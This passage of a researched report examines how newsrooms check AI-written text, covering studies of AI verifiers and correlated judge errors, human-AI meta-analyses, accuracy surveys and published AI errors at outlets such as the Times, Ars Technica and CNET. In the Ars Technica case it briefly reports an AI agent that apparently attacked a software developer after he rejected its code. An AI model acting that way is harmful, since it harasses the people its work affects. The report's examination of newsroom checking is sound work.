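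These scores are little evidence of accuracy, which was not among the five qualities GPT-4o rated in news stories. Qwen2.5, using only the abstract and without AI-Press, scored 3.76 for comprehensiveness, while the original articles from outlets such as Reuters and the BBC scored 3.67. An abstract can't give a model more information about the event than the reporter's full article contains, so GPT-4o either favored the model's style or gave credit for details it had made up. As with AutoJourn, whose bias detector also scored its own system's rewrites, the test had no outside check.

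*A Modular Approach to Automated News Generation Using Large Language Models* (Juárez Gambino, García Mendoza and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that involves a person earlier in the process. The writer enters a place, a date and some keywords. Software searches the feeds of three Mexican newspapers for similar articles, the writer picks the relevant ones, and a model drafts a story from them. The system has no verifier and only instructs the model not to invent anything.

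The researchers tried three ways of choosing the sources for 20 stories. The model tended to make things up when it had only the writer's keywords, and its drafts often contained inconsistencies when it had every article the search returned. The drafts were focused and accurate when the writer had chosen the articles, so the researchers kept that step manual. They compared the drafts by reading them and gave no error counts.

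In the main test, people judged 20 articles from each of five models. GPT-4o-mini did best on most criteria but included inaccurate information in 4 of its 20 articles, even though it worked from selected sources. With so few articles, the true rate could be from about 6% to 44%. The judges may also have missed some inaccuracies. In a story about a plan by Diego Maradona's heirs to sue to stop the auction of a trophy, GPT-4o-mini added that the auction had "generated significant interest in the market" and described what the heirs argued. Neither addition was in the text it received, yet the researchers praised the article for its extra information. A verifier that compared each sentence with the source should have flagged both.

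Juárez Gambino and colleagues recommend their system for semi-automated use, with editors still in charge. All five models are now old, so the error rate is a poor guide to current models. The finding about sources probably applies better to current models, since contradictory documents are a problem for any writer.

### When two checks miss the same errors

If one check isn't good enough, a newsroom can add another. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are faulty and each check catches 80% of faulty drafts. The first check misses 20. If the two checks miss errors independently, the second catches 16 of those 20, so the newsroom publishes four faulty stories, or 0.4% of all drafts.

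But the 20 drafts that got past the first check contain the errors that are hardest to notice, such as a missing attribution or an invented detail that sounds right. If the second check catches only 30% of them, it stops six and the newspaper publishes 14 faulty stories, or 1.4%. That is three and a half times as many as if the second check had caught 80%, the share each check catches when tested alone.

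AI judges do tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers to a prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always fail together. For two checks that each miss a share m of faulty drafts, with a correlation of ρ between their misses:

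P(both miss) = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.56, both checks miss about 13% of faulty drafts, so 1.3% of all drafts would be published with an error, very close to the pessimistic case above. Choosing between two answers is a different task from comparing a draft with its sources, so the correlation in a newsroom could be higher or lower.

Buying the second model from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found about as much overlap between leading models from different companies (a correlation of 0.42) as between three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). Using a different kind of software may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with models built specifically to make judgements and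 found that errors were correlated between the two kinds of model too.

Hossain and colleagues found that errors were much more independent when they paired a leading model with a small open one, with a correlation of only 0.07. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and a panel that included them was slightly less accurate by majority vote than the three leading models alone (91.5% against 93.3%).

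It still makes sense not to let a model check its own work. In Yao's study, GPT-4o misjudged 4.7% of the claims in its own stories and 1.4% of those in GLM's, though differences between the stories could explain part of the gap.

Extra checks also reject more sound drafts. If each of two checks wrongly stops 5% of them, the two together stop nearly 10%, or about 88 of the 900 in the example. Somebody has to read those drafts or discard them.

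### Agreement with a source

A verifier can determine whether a draft agrees with a source, which for some tasks is nearly everything an editor needs to know. When a tool shortens a story that a reporter wrote and an editor approved, the source is that story, which people have already checked. A verifier with a measured catch rate could reasonably make the final check on such summaries, whatever the check's legal status. It would still need to look for important facts that the summary left out as well as claims that the story doesn't support.

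A verifier's approval means less when the source is wrong. If the clerk miscounted and the minutes record an 8 to 4 vote as 7 to 5, the verifier will pass the wrong figure and reject the right one from a reporter who was in the room. If the writing tool and the verifier search the same archive, both will find the old articles that name Ruth Marlow as council leader, and the verifier will confirm the error with a link. Giving the verifier a different source, such as a current list of office-holders, would help more here than a better model.

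Some questions can't be answered by checking documents. A verifier can confirm from the minutes that Cllr Hale asked to see the survey of the pool building, but the minutes don't show whether the council ever had one. A model might suggest that question, but a reporter would have to ring the council to find out.

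## How well human editors catch AI errors, and what checking costs

*The GenAI Catch-22* (Reisjå and Løvlie, 2026) cites a study of newsroom AI guidelines in 17 countries, which found that almost all the guidelines require a person to supervise the technology. This helps only if the person notices the errors, and nobody seems to have measured how often editors do so in AI-written news. A simple experiment would be to put known errors into machine-written drafts, give the drafts to working editors with a normal deadline, and count the errors they correct. Without such a measurement, the case for human checking depends on indirect evidence, some of which is discouraging.

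### Why editors miss errors

To check a claim, an editor has to go to a source, for example by reading the meeting minutes or ringing the council. If a story contains 30 claims and each takes a minute to check, a full check takes half an hour. An editor with only five minutes will check the claims that look wrong and trust the rest.

Editors can use style fairly well to decide what to check in human copy, where mistakes often come with warning signs. A reporter who isn't sure when the swimming pool opened may write a vague sentence or leave a gap, but an LLM writes an invented date as smoothly as a real one. Style may not reveal that a machine wrote the text, either. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people, who could not reliably distinguish news written by six LLMs from news written by people. The participants were not editors, and recognising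 machine text is different from finding an error in it. Still, an editor probably can't use style to decide which AI-written stories need a closer look.

More time would help with these problems, but it would help less with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement or other evidence should overrule it. Suppose an editor knows that David Pell took over the council last week, but reads "council leader Ruth Marlow" in a draft and decides that she must have misremembered. Similarly, in a 2023 experiment, ChatGPT's convincing but wrong analysis of a difficult task misled many management consultants. Those who used it were about 20% less likely to make the correct recommendation.

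### Errors that journalists read aloud

*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest thing to a direct test in a newsroom. For 14 weeks, five journalism students used a tool built on GPT-4 to turn news articles into short TikTok videos. The tool suggested characters and wrote a script. The students chose among the suggestions, typically rewrote about half of the script, and filmed themselves performing it. One of the researchers, acting as editor, reviewed each video before publication.

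The students made 26 videos, 20 of them with the tool. The editor found 15 major problems, meaning ones that required refilming the whole video, and 19 minor ones. She traced 11 of the major problems and 15 of the minor ones to the AI. The students had read the problem lines, since they spoke them on camera. One script attributed information to "a little bird". When the editor asked why they had kept such phrases, a typical answer was "I guess it seemed OK."

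Two professional television journalists, who made three videos each, did much the same, and nine of their 14 problems came from the tool. One performed a line about "training my own railings" and later explained, "The AI said it; I thought it was a thing." Both were experts in news but new to this kind of video, and Wang and colleagues think the journalists treated the AI as the expert.

The study can't provide a catch rate because it counted only the problems the editor noticed. Most of these were faults of tone, length or clarity, such as a script that sounded like an advertisement, and few were false statements. The AI tool's share of the problems also makes it look worse than it was, because the students used it for most of the videos and the editor blamed it for any faulty line it had drafted, even if a student had edited the script.

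Even so, the study is good evidence that a person working with an AI tool can miss errors that are obvious to someone else. It also suggests that people can learn to catch them. After criticism from the editor, both professionals made a third video that needed no changes, and two of the students eventually made one that needed none. The team was also good at noticing socially inappropriate suggestions. For example, when the tool proposed that students play pregnant Black women in a story about birth support, the team changed the characters.

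### Adding a person to an AI system

Researchers have tested people working with AI much more thoroughly in other fields. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, as an editor does. The researchers converted every result into an effect size called Hedges' g, which is roughly:

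g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

A positive g means that the combination did better than the comparison. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| People with AI, compared with | Average g |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when the task was choosing between options | −0.27 |
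| The better of the two, when the task was creating content | +0.19 (could be chance) |
| The better of the two, when people were better than AI | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when AI was better than people | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The last two rows explain much of this. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. The AI was also right 73% of the time when detecting fake hotel reviews, but adding people lowered accuracy to 69%, because people alone managed only 55%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

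Within a single article, an editor can be better than the model at some checks and worse at others. She is probably more reliable on who leads the council and whether a quotation sounds like the councillor. A model may be better at detecting that the savings figure in the ninth paragraph differs from the one in the second. Giving each the checks it does best would make sense, but only three of the experiments tried a fixed division like this, and their average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance.

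Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so AI now outperforms people at more tasks, and a person with the final say may make the result worse more often. To see how this could happen in a newsroom, suppose an editor sometimes "corrects" things that were right:

errors after checking = errors in the draft × (1 − catch rate) + correct claims × share the editor spoils

Suppose an editor checks a draft with 30 claims, catching half of the errors but wrongly changing one correct claim in 200. If 1% of the claims are wrong on average, she removes 0.15 errors per story and adds 0.15, so the average number of errors stays the same. If 4.1% are wrong, the rate at which Xu and colleagues found that claims in Google's summaries conflicted with the cited pages, she removes about 0.6 errors and adds 0.14. By this count, an editor who improves a poor tool's drafts can make no difference to a better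 tool's. But the count gives all errors equal weight, and an editor who removes a false accusation of fraud but misspells a street name has still improved the story.

People can also give AI too little weight. In a study of radiologists, the AI was more accurate than most of the doctors, but showing them its assessments did not improve their accuracy on average, according to an interview from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. The assessments helped when the AI was confident, but when it was uncertain, the radiologists did worse than without it. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* identifies double-counting as one cause. The radiologists treated the AI's assessment as separate evidence, although both were often looking at the same information. An editor who has read the same past articles as the AI tool could easily make this mistake.

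The same experiments can be read more hopefully, because participants had little chance to find out when the AI was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues went back to the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten gave participants feedback by telling them the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice or feedback.

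With feedback, people and AI together scored slightly above the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it slightly below (−0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider in experiments where the AI explained its answers, with scores of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. None of the experiments compared feedback with no feedback directly, so other differences between them could explain the gap. The television journalists stopped accepting bad lines once someone pointed them out, which fits the idea that feedback helps, but most editors get much less feedback than they did.

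### How often ordinary news is wrong

Newspapers published plenty of errors before they had LLMs. In the largest accuracy survey of US newspapers, published in 2005, the journalism researcher Scott Maier sent 4,800 local stories from 14 papers to their sources and asked whether they saw any errors. The sources found a factual error in 48% of the stories they reviewed. Including "subjective" errors, such as a missing fact or a quotation out of context, raised the figure to 61%. Maier's table of earlier surveys, which Stray reproduces on his blog, goes back to 1936, and every survey in it found errors in at least 41% of stories.

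Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl (2012), in *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy*, repeated the survey at ten European papers:

| | United States | Switzerland | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories that a source reviewed | 3,287 | 504 | 154 |
| Response rate | 68% | 50% | 15% |
| Stories with a factual error | 48% | 60% | 52% |
| Stories with a subjective error | 47% | 56% | 56% |
| Average severity of factual errors (1 = minor, 7 = major) | 2.8 | 2.5 | 2.7 |

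The most common factual errors in the US stories were misquotations, which appeared in 21% of the stories, followed by wrong headlines and wrong numbers. Sources most often blamed the reporter's poor understanding of the subject, then deadline pressure.

Sources with a complaint may be more likely to return a questionnaire. If every US source who didn't reply had found nothing wrong, the share of stories with a factual error would be 33% instead of 48%. The same assumption would reduce the Italian figure to 8%, so the Italian survey shows very little. Sources also disagree with reporters about what counts as an error, and an earlier study found that sources are less critical of reporters they know. But researchers in Ireland got a similar result when they checked the facts themselves, finding at least one error in 29 of 54 newspaper items.

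Porlezza and colleagues mention that at least two full-time editors traditionally read a story at a US newspaper before publication. Nearly half of the published stories still contained errors. Some were almost impossible to catch at a desk, because an editor who wasn't at the interview can't tell that a quotation is wrong. A quotation invented by an LLM is just as hard to catch unless the editor has the reporter's notes or recording.

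Maier's 48% isn't directly comparable with the EBU and BBC's finding that 20% of chatbot answers had significant accuracy problems, so the two figures don't show that chatbots are more accurate than newspapers. Maier's figure includes misspellings and wrong job titles, and his judges had first-hand knowledge of the events. The broadcasters' journalists counted only significant problems, in answers that were often based on newspaper reporting.

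Russell and colleagues applied the same fact check to US newspaper articles that their detector flagged as AI-generated and to those it labelled human-written. The flagged articles were 8.2 times more likely to contain hallucinated claims. These articles had been published, so whatever checks the papers had were not enough. The ratio doesn't show how common such claims were, and some of it may reflect differences between newspapers, since AI text was more common at small papers, which may also have fewer editors.

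AI text can also add new errors to old ones. A model that rewrites a story containing a misquotation will normally repeat the misquotation. Newspapers do much the same with agency copy. Porlezza and colleagues cite a German study in which around 90% of agency reports were correct, but newspapers passed on the errors in the rest.

Editors rarely find out what they missed. Only one in ten of the people Maier surveyed had told the newspaper about an error, according to Poynter. Of those who hadn't, some thought the errors didn't matter and others assumed nobody would respond. Maier's follow-up study of 1,220 stories with errors found that newspapers left almost 98% of the errors uncorrected, according to Newswatch's *Almost 98 per cent of errors in US newspapers go uncorrected* (2007).

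A newsroom's belief that its checks work is weak evidence that they do. In Cleveland, where an AI "rewrite desk" turns reporters' material into articles, the reporter and a second staff member both check each article. They have found that the AI gets quotations wrong more often than anything else. A manager told the Columbia Journalism Review that no AI error had been published. Two checks, including one by the person who gathered the facts, may well be effective. But if a newsroom publishes ten stories with errors and each has a one-in-ten chance of producing a complaint, there is a 35% chance that it hears about none of them.

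Stray proposed that newsrooms check a couple of randomly chosen published stories every day, either by asking the sources or by having another reporter verify the facts. Checking sixty stories a month would estimate the error rate to within about 12 percentage points, and several months of checks would narrow that range. Telling editors which errors they had let through would also give them the feedback missing from most of the experiments.

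### Four Norwegian newsrooms in an election

Reisjå and Løvlie studied how checking worked in practice during Norway's parliamentary election in September 2025. They held 13 interviews with nine people at the broadcasters NRK and TV2 and the newspapers VG and Dagbladet between January and November. Four were the managers in charge of AI, who each gave two interviews. The other five were journalists who worked on party selection quizzes, which ask voters about political issues and show which parties they agree with. Users completed NRK's quiz 2.9 million times and VG's 2.2 million times, in an election with 3.2 million votes.

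All four organisations had trained their staff and required a person to approve AI-generated content, with any exceptions clearly marked. The managers trusted their journalists to notice problems. But the quiz makers at TV2, VG and Dagbladet had never made such a quiz and had little experience of political journalism. TV2 gave the job to a student intern, who understood that the experienced political reporters were needed elsewhere.

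The intern used two AI tools to search the party programmes and write summaries, which she then rephrased. "Whenever something looked wrong to me, I asked follow-up questions," she said. She did not always ask otherwise, and she said four or five errors ended up in the quiz as a result. The AI had also written a question with the phrase "working capital", which opponents of Norway's wealth tax use as an argument. The intern didn't recognise the phrase as political, but an economics journalist did when she sent the quiz round for comment, and the intern removed it.

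Dagbladet's quiz maker put his questions to two AI systems and double-checked the facts where their answers differed. This saves time, but it misses any error that both systems make, and Hossain and colleagues found that leading models often fail on the same questions. The quiz maker's coworkers checked the quiz before publication, but he didn't know whether they had used AI.

NRK's quiz maker was the most experienced of the group and used AI least. He had planned to rely on it heavily but found errors, some of them serious, and correcting them took longer than doing the work himself. By then NRK had added parties and questions to the quiz because it expected AI to help, which left him with "an insane amount of work".

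Reisjå and Løvlie argue from these accounts that AI could deskill journalists. Newsrooms need experts to catch AI's errors, and journalists become experts by doing the work. If AI does it instead, they will lose their skills or never acquire them, and the newsroom will be unable to supervise the tools it depends on. The researchers draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article "Ironies of Automation", which made a similar point about skills that people no longer practise. They add that the economics journalist could help only with enough time and knowledge and the intern's trust, and that AI could weaken all three.

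*On Controlled Change* (2025) gives a more reassuring account, based on interviews in Dutch newsrooms. Journalists there were experimenting cautiously, knew AI's limitations and regarded it as a tool that could not replace their judgement. Reisjå and Løvlie saw some of this caution in Norway too, where all four organisations dropped their plans for party selection quizzes powered by generative AI, partly because the answers weren't accurate enough. But they object that a newsroom has replaced expertise if it gives an expert's job to an intern with an AI tool, whatever its staff say about AI's proper role.

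Interviews are good evidence that something happened, especially when people admit to their own mistakes. They also show things that a count of errors would miss, such as the intern's habit of checking only what looked wrong, but they can't show how often errors get through. Nobody counted the errors in earlier quizzes that people made without AI, so the intern's four or five could be more or fewer than usual. The contrast between her and NRK's quiz maker fits the idea that experts notice more, but they are only two people, and they used different tools.

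The evidence for deskilling is weaker still. The study lasted ten months and did not test anyone's skills. The inexperienced quiz makers had never had the expertise, so they could not have lost it to AI. The interviews do support the claim that newsrooms are already using AI in place of expertise. Gradual loss of skill is a reasonable prediction. Wang and colleagues saw no such loss over 14 weeks, though they thought it might appear after a year.

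Reisjå and Løvlie chose to study an election because they expected journalists to be especially careful then, so any errors would probably occur at other times too. The TV2 case suggests that an election can instead make newsrooms less careful, because their best people are too busy to check. Reisjå discloses that she was on leave from a job at NRK and had once worked for VG. Løvlie had no ties to the people they interviewed.

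There are signs of similar trouble at smaller Norwegian papers. Silvola (2026), in *KI-mentorene har rundet 60 redaksjoner*, reports that two AI mentors from the local newspapers' association visited 60 newsrooms in a year. One of them acknowledged having seen serious cases, and the mentors said their job was often to slow newsrooms down. Editors at Fjell-Ljom, a local paper in Røros, tried AI in hundreds of stories and concluded that a good model isn't enough and that the newsroom has to control the workflow (Vold, 2026, *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*).

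### When checking saves time

How long checking takes depends mainly on what the checker already knows. Trattner asked three Norwegian news organisations what their human checks cost, and none had measured it. The best figures he got were estimates from the development editor of Bergens Tidende, a regional daily whose reporters publish 15 to 20 stories of their own a day. The newspaper doesn't let AI write these stories, but AI writes a short version of each finished one. The reporter checks the short version, and then an editor does.

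By the development editor's estimate, a reporter who knows the story needs at most about two minutes to check the AI version, and sometimes only seconds. The editor then spends another one or two minutes on it. A reporter would need three to five minutes to write the short version herself. About one AI version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or the summary misses what the reporter considers the main point. Hallucinations almost never occur, he said, and the newspaper knows of no critical mistake it has published this way. These are one person's guesses about his own newsroom. Trattner also discloses that Bergens Tidende helps fund his research centre, and that he is preparing a grant application with Fjell-Ljom.

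On these figures, the time saved on each summary is:

time saved = w − c − f × r

Here w is the time to write a summary by hand, c the time to check the AI's version, f the share of versions that need fixing, and r the time a fix takes. Suppose w is 4 minutes, c is 1 minute, f is 10%, and every fix means rewriting the whole summary, so r is also 4 minutes. The reporter saves 2.6 minutes per story, or 40 to 50 minutes a day across the newsroom. This assumes an editor would also read a handwritten summary. If the editor's check is an extra step, the reporter's and editor's checks could together take 4 minutes in the worst case, longer than a quick reporter needs to write the summary.

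An editor who hasn't read the story has to read it before checking the summary. Reading a 600-word article takes about two and a half minutes, which brings the check to around 3.5 minutes and reduces the time saved to six seconds. AI then saves time only if fewer than one in eight summaries need fixing, compared with fewer than three-quarters when the reporter does the checking.

The reporter can check AI's output quickly because she has already spent hours learning the story. If AI did the reporting as well, nobody in the newsroom would know the story, and every check would start from scratch. In *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (2026), five of the local journalists interviewed raised a similar concern, that verifying AI's output adds work instead of saving time. One called this an "efficiency trap". In a survey by the software company Workday that Trattner cites, office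 workers lost nearly 40% of the time AI had saved them to rework, though their documents were longer than a news summary.

The reporter can miss some faults. If she misheard a figure, she will approve a summary that repeats it. She may also overlook a missing "Cllr Reid said", because she knows who said it. An editor reading the summary for the first time is more likely to ask whose opinion it is, so the editor's extra minute may be worth paying for. The estimate of one fix in ten includes only the faults that somebody noticed. If reporters and editors together notice 80% of faulty summaries, then 12.5% of summaries are faulty before checking, and the paper publishes about three faulty ones a week, mostly with small faults.

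Some AI projects produce more output than staff can check. NRK hoped to use AI to analyse 10,000 TikTok videos for misleading claims before the election. It scaled the project down partly because its staff could not go through 10,000 AI-generated fact checks, just as they could not watch all the videos.

The business site Quartz shows how little time a person may have for each article. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under one byline on 8 October 2026, on subjects from dog breeds to cybersecurity. He estimated that the writer produced around 20,000 words a day, or about 385 per article, mostly rewritten from other sources. In an eight-hour day, that leaves about nine minutes for each article.

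A reporter at Bergens Tidende spends less than nine minutes checking a summary, but she is checking only a few sentences about a story she has just written. The person at Quartz has nine minutes to find each story, produce the article and check it, without having reported any of it first-hand. If an article contains 20 checkable claims, that allows less than half a minute for each, even if everything else takes no time. Other people may have helped, or the writer may have prepared some of the articles earlier or worked a longer day. Waugh did not check the articles for errors, so his count shows only that a thorough check of each one was very unlikely.

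## Published errors and the checks that failed

Nobody has measured how many AI errors editors catch, but some of the errors they miss become public, and the corrections often show how the newsroom had checked the text. Tobitt (2026) keeps a running list of such cases, *AI in journalism*, for Press Gazette, a British trade publication. Much of her list concerns invented freelancers and experts, which is a different problem. Eight cases, four of them from her list, have enough detail to test the argument for human editors.

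### Nobody read it first

VGX, an experimental news app from the Norwegian newspaper VG, runs around the clock with no editors on shift. Software groups incoming articles and videos by meaning and assigns each one to a new or existing story. AI agents then write the text. Langer reports in her newsletter *News Machines* that VG's editor-in-chief, Gard Steiro, showed other editors some of VGX's mistakes at a conference in Copenhagen. The app had named the king of Sweden as Norway's head of state, presented an item about a minor Swedish celebrity as breaking news, published a summary containing the system's internal reasoning, and written a story in a mixture of Norwegian and Swedish.

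Almost any Norwegian who read these stories before publication would have stopped them. Software might have caught some of them too, for example by comparing the king's title with a list of current office-holders. The celebrity story would have been harder for software to catch, because every sentence in it may have been true.

VG runs VGX as a separate app so that it can experiment without risking trust in the main newspaper. Steiro said the app probably won't survive, but VG's main product already uses the app's grouping software to tell returning readers what has changed since their last visit. Keeping the app separate is a reasonable way to limit the damage from errors, although VGX still misidentified the king to its own readers.

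In December 2025 the Washington Post launched a similar experiment under its own name, "Your Personal Podcast", which turns the paper's reporting into audio on topics and at lengths that each listener chooses. *Washington Post’s AI-generated podcasts rife with errors, fictional quotes* (Tani, 2025) reports that staff found misattributed and invented quotations within 48 hours. Some scripts also presented a source's opinion as the Post's own position, which is worse than ordinary misattribution because the newspaper itself appears to hold the view.

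Editors could not have read every script, since each listener might get a different one. But the Post had tested samples before the launch. *‘Iterate through’* (Tani, 2025) reports that between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed in three rounds of testing. Testers were told to fail a script when in doubt, so the share with serious errors was probably lower. The internal review concluded that small changes to the prompt were unlikely to help much. The product team recommended launching anyway, with a label warning of errors.

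The people who checked the podcasts therefore did their job but had no power to stop the release. A Post spokesperson defended the launch as normal product development and noted that the podcast was still in beta. The app advises listeners to "verify information" against the source material (NPR, *Questions of accuracy arise as Washington Post uses AI*, 2025), though few people will do that while driving or cooking.

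Editors who monitor automatically generated text can also fall behind it. At Politico, a tool called LETO updated its summaries so quickly that editors could barely keep up, and it put factual and spelling errors on the home page, according to MediaPost's *AI fail politico tool generates factual errors*.

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer supplement with a reading list that began with *Tidewater Dreams*, a climate novel it attributed to Isabel Allende. Allende never wrote the book, and the list credited other real authors with invented titles, according to Axios' *Chicago paper's "reading list" full of fake, likely AI-generated titles* (2025). CBS News found that the last five books on the list were real, though none was new. Another article in the supplement quoted a supposed Cornell food anthropologist who does not work at the university and may not exist.

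A freelancer had used an AI agent to produce the list for King Features, a Hearst-owned company that licenses material to newspapers. King bans AI-written content and said the freelancer had not disclosed using AI. The Sun-Times said the supplement ran "without review from our editorial team". Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, quotes an interview saying that the paper's owner had never reviewed King's inserts, partly because they came from a newspaper publisher. Telander's *What the Sun-Times’ AI blunder says about the future of journalism* recounts that the chief executive, Melissa Bell, later wrote that she had "quickly approved" continuing the arrangement without looking into it closely.

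*At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage* (2025) points out that the freelancer, King's editors and staff at two newspapers could all have stopped the list, which *The Philadelphia Inquirer* also printed. Each of them could assume that somebody else had checked it. A web search for the first title would have raised doubts, and readers on social media soon noticed the problem. The *Sun-Times* removed the section from its electronic edition. It now requires licensed content to meet its editorial standards and identifies that content as coming from outside.

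### Approved without checking the source

On 14 April 2026 *The New York Times* quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, as saying that members of Parliament who had left his party for the Liberals "should resign their seats tonight and run in a by-election tomorrow." Poilievre never said this. The paper's Canada bureau chief had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks, and the tool had returned links to a video of a speech along with what looked like quotations from it. The Times told Cyca (2026), for *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, that the remark was an AI-generated summary.

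In the speech, Poilievre suggested that voters should be able to petition to remove a member who switches parties, so the false quotation misrepresented his proposal as well as his words.

In its editors' note, the Times blamed the reporter for not checking the tool's output. The tool had supplied a link to the video, so the reporter could have checked by watching it. The paper's policy also requires editors to review any work involving generative AI, but an editor has little reason to suspect that a quotation with a named speaker and a date came from AI.

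A reader noticed the error the day after publication, when she could not find the remark in Poilievre's March speeches. She asked the bureau chief about it on Bluesky, a social network. The correction appeared on 1 May, 17 days after the article. The Times explained that the bureau chief did not use Bluesky regularly. Later that month, the paper reminded its freelancers not to submit AI-generated material, according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026). The reminder would not have covered the bureau chief, who is on staff, and the Times said it was unrelated to recent events.

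In February 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica published invented quotations despite its ban on AI-generated material outside clearly labelled demonstrations. They appeared in a story about an AI agent that had apparently attacked a software developer, Scott Shambaugh, for rejecting its code. One quotation, which began "As autonomous systems become more common", predicted that people would find it harder to tell human intent from machine output. Ars Technica attributed it to Shambaugh's blog, where it did not appear, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

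One of the story's two reporters, Benj Edwards, took responsibility. He had been working in bed with a fever, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026), and had tried an AI tool meant to extract exact passages from the blog. The tool refused to process the post because it described harassment, so Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with paraphrases, which he put in the article as quotations without comparing them with the original, although searching the blog for any of them would have taken seconds.

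Shambaugh wrote on his blog that he had never said or written the words. Ars Technica pulled the article the same day, according to 404 Media, and apologised in its *Editor's Note* (2026). It later dismissed Edwards. A ban on AI writing could not have prevented the error, because by Edwards's account people wrote the article and AI text entered only through his notes. The site's new rules cover that stage by barring reporters from using AI to generate, extract or summarise anything they attribute to a named source, even as a paraphrase. This is less convenient, but it doesn't depend on a tired reporter remembering to check.

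In May 2026, a journalist at the Danish newspaper Berlingske used an AI tool to summarise what experts had said in an earlier article, but the tool never received the article and made up the summary. Berlingske removed seven paragraphs and suspended the journalist. Its rules required a journalist to process any AI material, and the editor-in-chief said this had not happened.

CNET's editors did more work on their AI drafts than the reporters in these cases did on their quotations. In November 2022, the technology site began using its own AI engine to draft short explainers on personal finance. Editors produced the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts. After criticism of factual errors in one story, CNET audited all 77 stories and corrected 41 of them (53%). The editor-in-chief said a small number needed substantial correction. Others had problems such as transposed numbers and incomplete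 company names. CNET paused the tool and made its AI disclosure more prominent.

CNET's audit found that 53% of the published stories drafted by its AI engine needed a correction, even though people had worked on every draft. CNET found this out only because somebody complained about one of the stories. The audit is better evidence about the editing than about the engine, which is long out of date. The 53% does not prove that the engine was worse than a human writer. In Scott Maier's survey of US newspapers, sources reported factual errors in 48% of ordinary stories, though he counted errors differently.

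A newsroom may fail to carry out a check that its own rules require. In 2025 the Danish newspaper Politiken published a fact box with errors about an author's prizes and books. Someone had used an open AI tool instead of the paper's own, which draws on its archive. In its correction, Politiken said that its procedures always required human control, but that this control "was not carried out properly".

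The Daily Beast, a US news site, experimented with AI-written "cheats", 150-word summaries of news stories. Arana (2026) reports in *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts* that an error got through despite the guardrails. The Daily Beast promises in its code that journalists and editors will take part at every step and that AI-assisted work will be "rigorously fact-checked before publication". If nobody did the check, the site could have its software block publication until an editor has compared the summary with the story. If someone checked and missed the error, requiring another approval might not help. The failure is discouraging in either case, because few AI texts are easier to check than a 150-word summary of a story the editor can read.

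Some published articles contain mistakes that an editor could catch without expert knowledge or a source document, which suggests that nobody read them attentively. In May 2026 a *Telegraph* article on Donald Trump's dealings with China contained an apparent chatbot suggestion for subheadings that would "maintain that authoritative, broadsheet pace". In July *Marie Claire Australia* left in a comment explaining why one phrase about a film villain sounded better than another. The magazine's publisher said the reporter had followed company policy and that its team edits everything it publishes.

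### When the checker knew the story

A case at *The Sacramento Bee* casts more doubt on the argument that a reporter who knows a story can quickly check an AI version of it. The newspaper's owner, McClatchy, has a "Content Scaling Agent" that rewrites finished stories for different audiences, and it told staff that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts." In April 2026 the *Bee* used the tool on a story about sexual assault allegations against a congressman, and one sentence in the AI version mixed up the experiences of different accusers.

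The reporters behind the original story had reviewed this version, as company policy required, but missed the mistake. According to CJR, someone noticed it after publication and the newspaper removed the line without a correction, apparently against McClatchy's own policy. McClatchy disputes this account, saying that its journalists had confirmed the article was factual and that an editor made the change because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement.

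Nobody outside the newspaper can tell how carefully the reporters read the text. They may have skimmed it, or read it closely but unconsciously supplied the right attribution because they knew who had said what. CJR suggests that the tool created extra work by making reporters look for mistakes they would never have made themselves. In a story with several anonymous accusers, a general instruction to review the text is probably not enough. A reporter would have to match each statement with a person in her notes.

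### When the checker had no warning

The Ars Technica story had a second author, Kyle Orland, who had nothing to do with the false quotations. Edwards wrote that Orland had trusted him to provide accurate ones, according to Aftermath's *Story about AI being mean gets pulled because journalist used AI*. Orland could have checked the quotations against Shambaugh's blog, but co-authors divide the work to avoid repeating each other's research. Orland could not tell from the draft that the quotations had come from ChatGPT.

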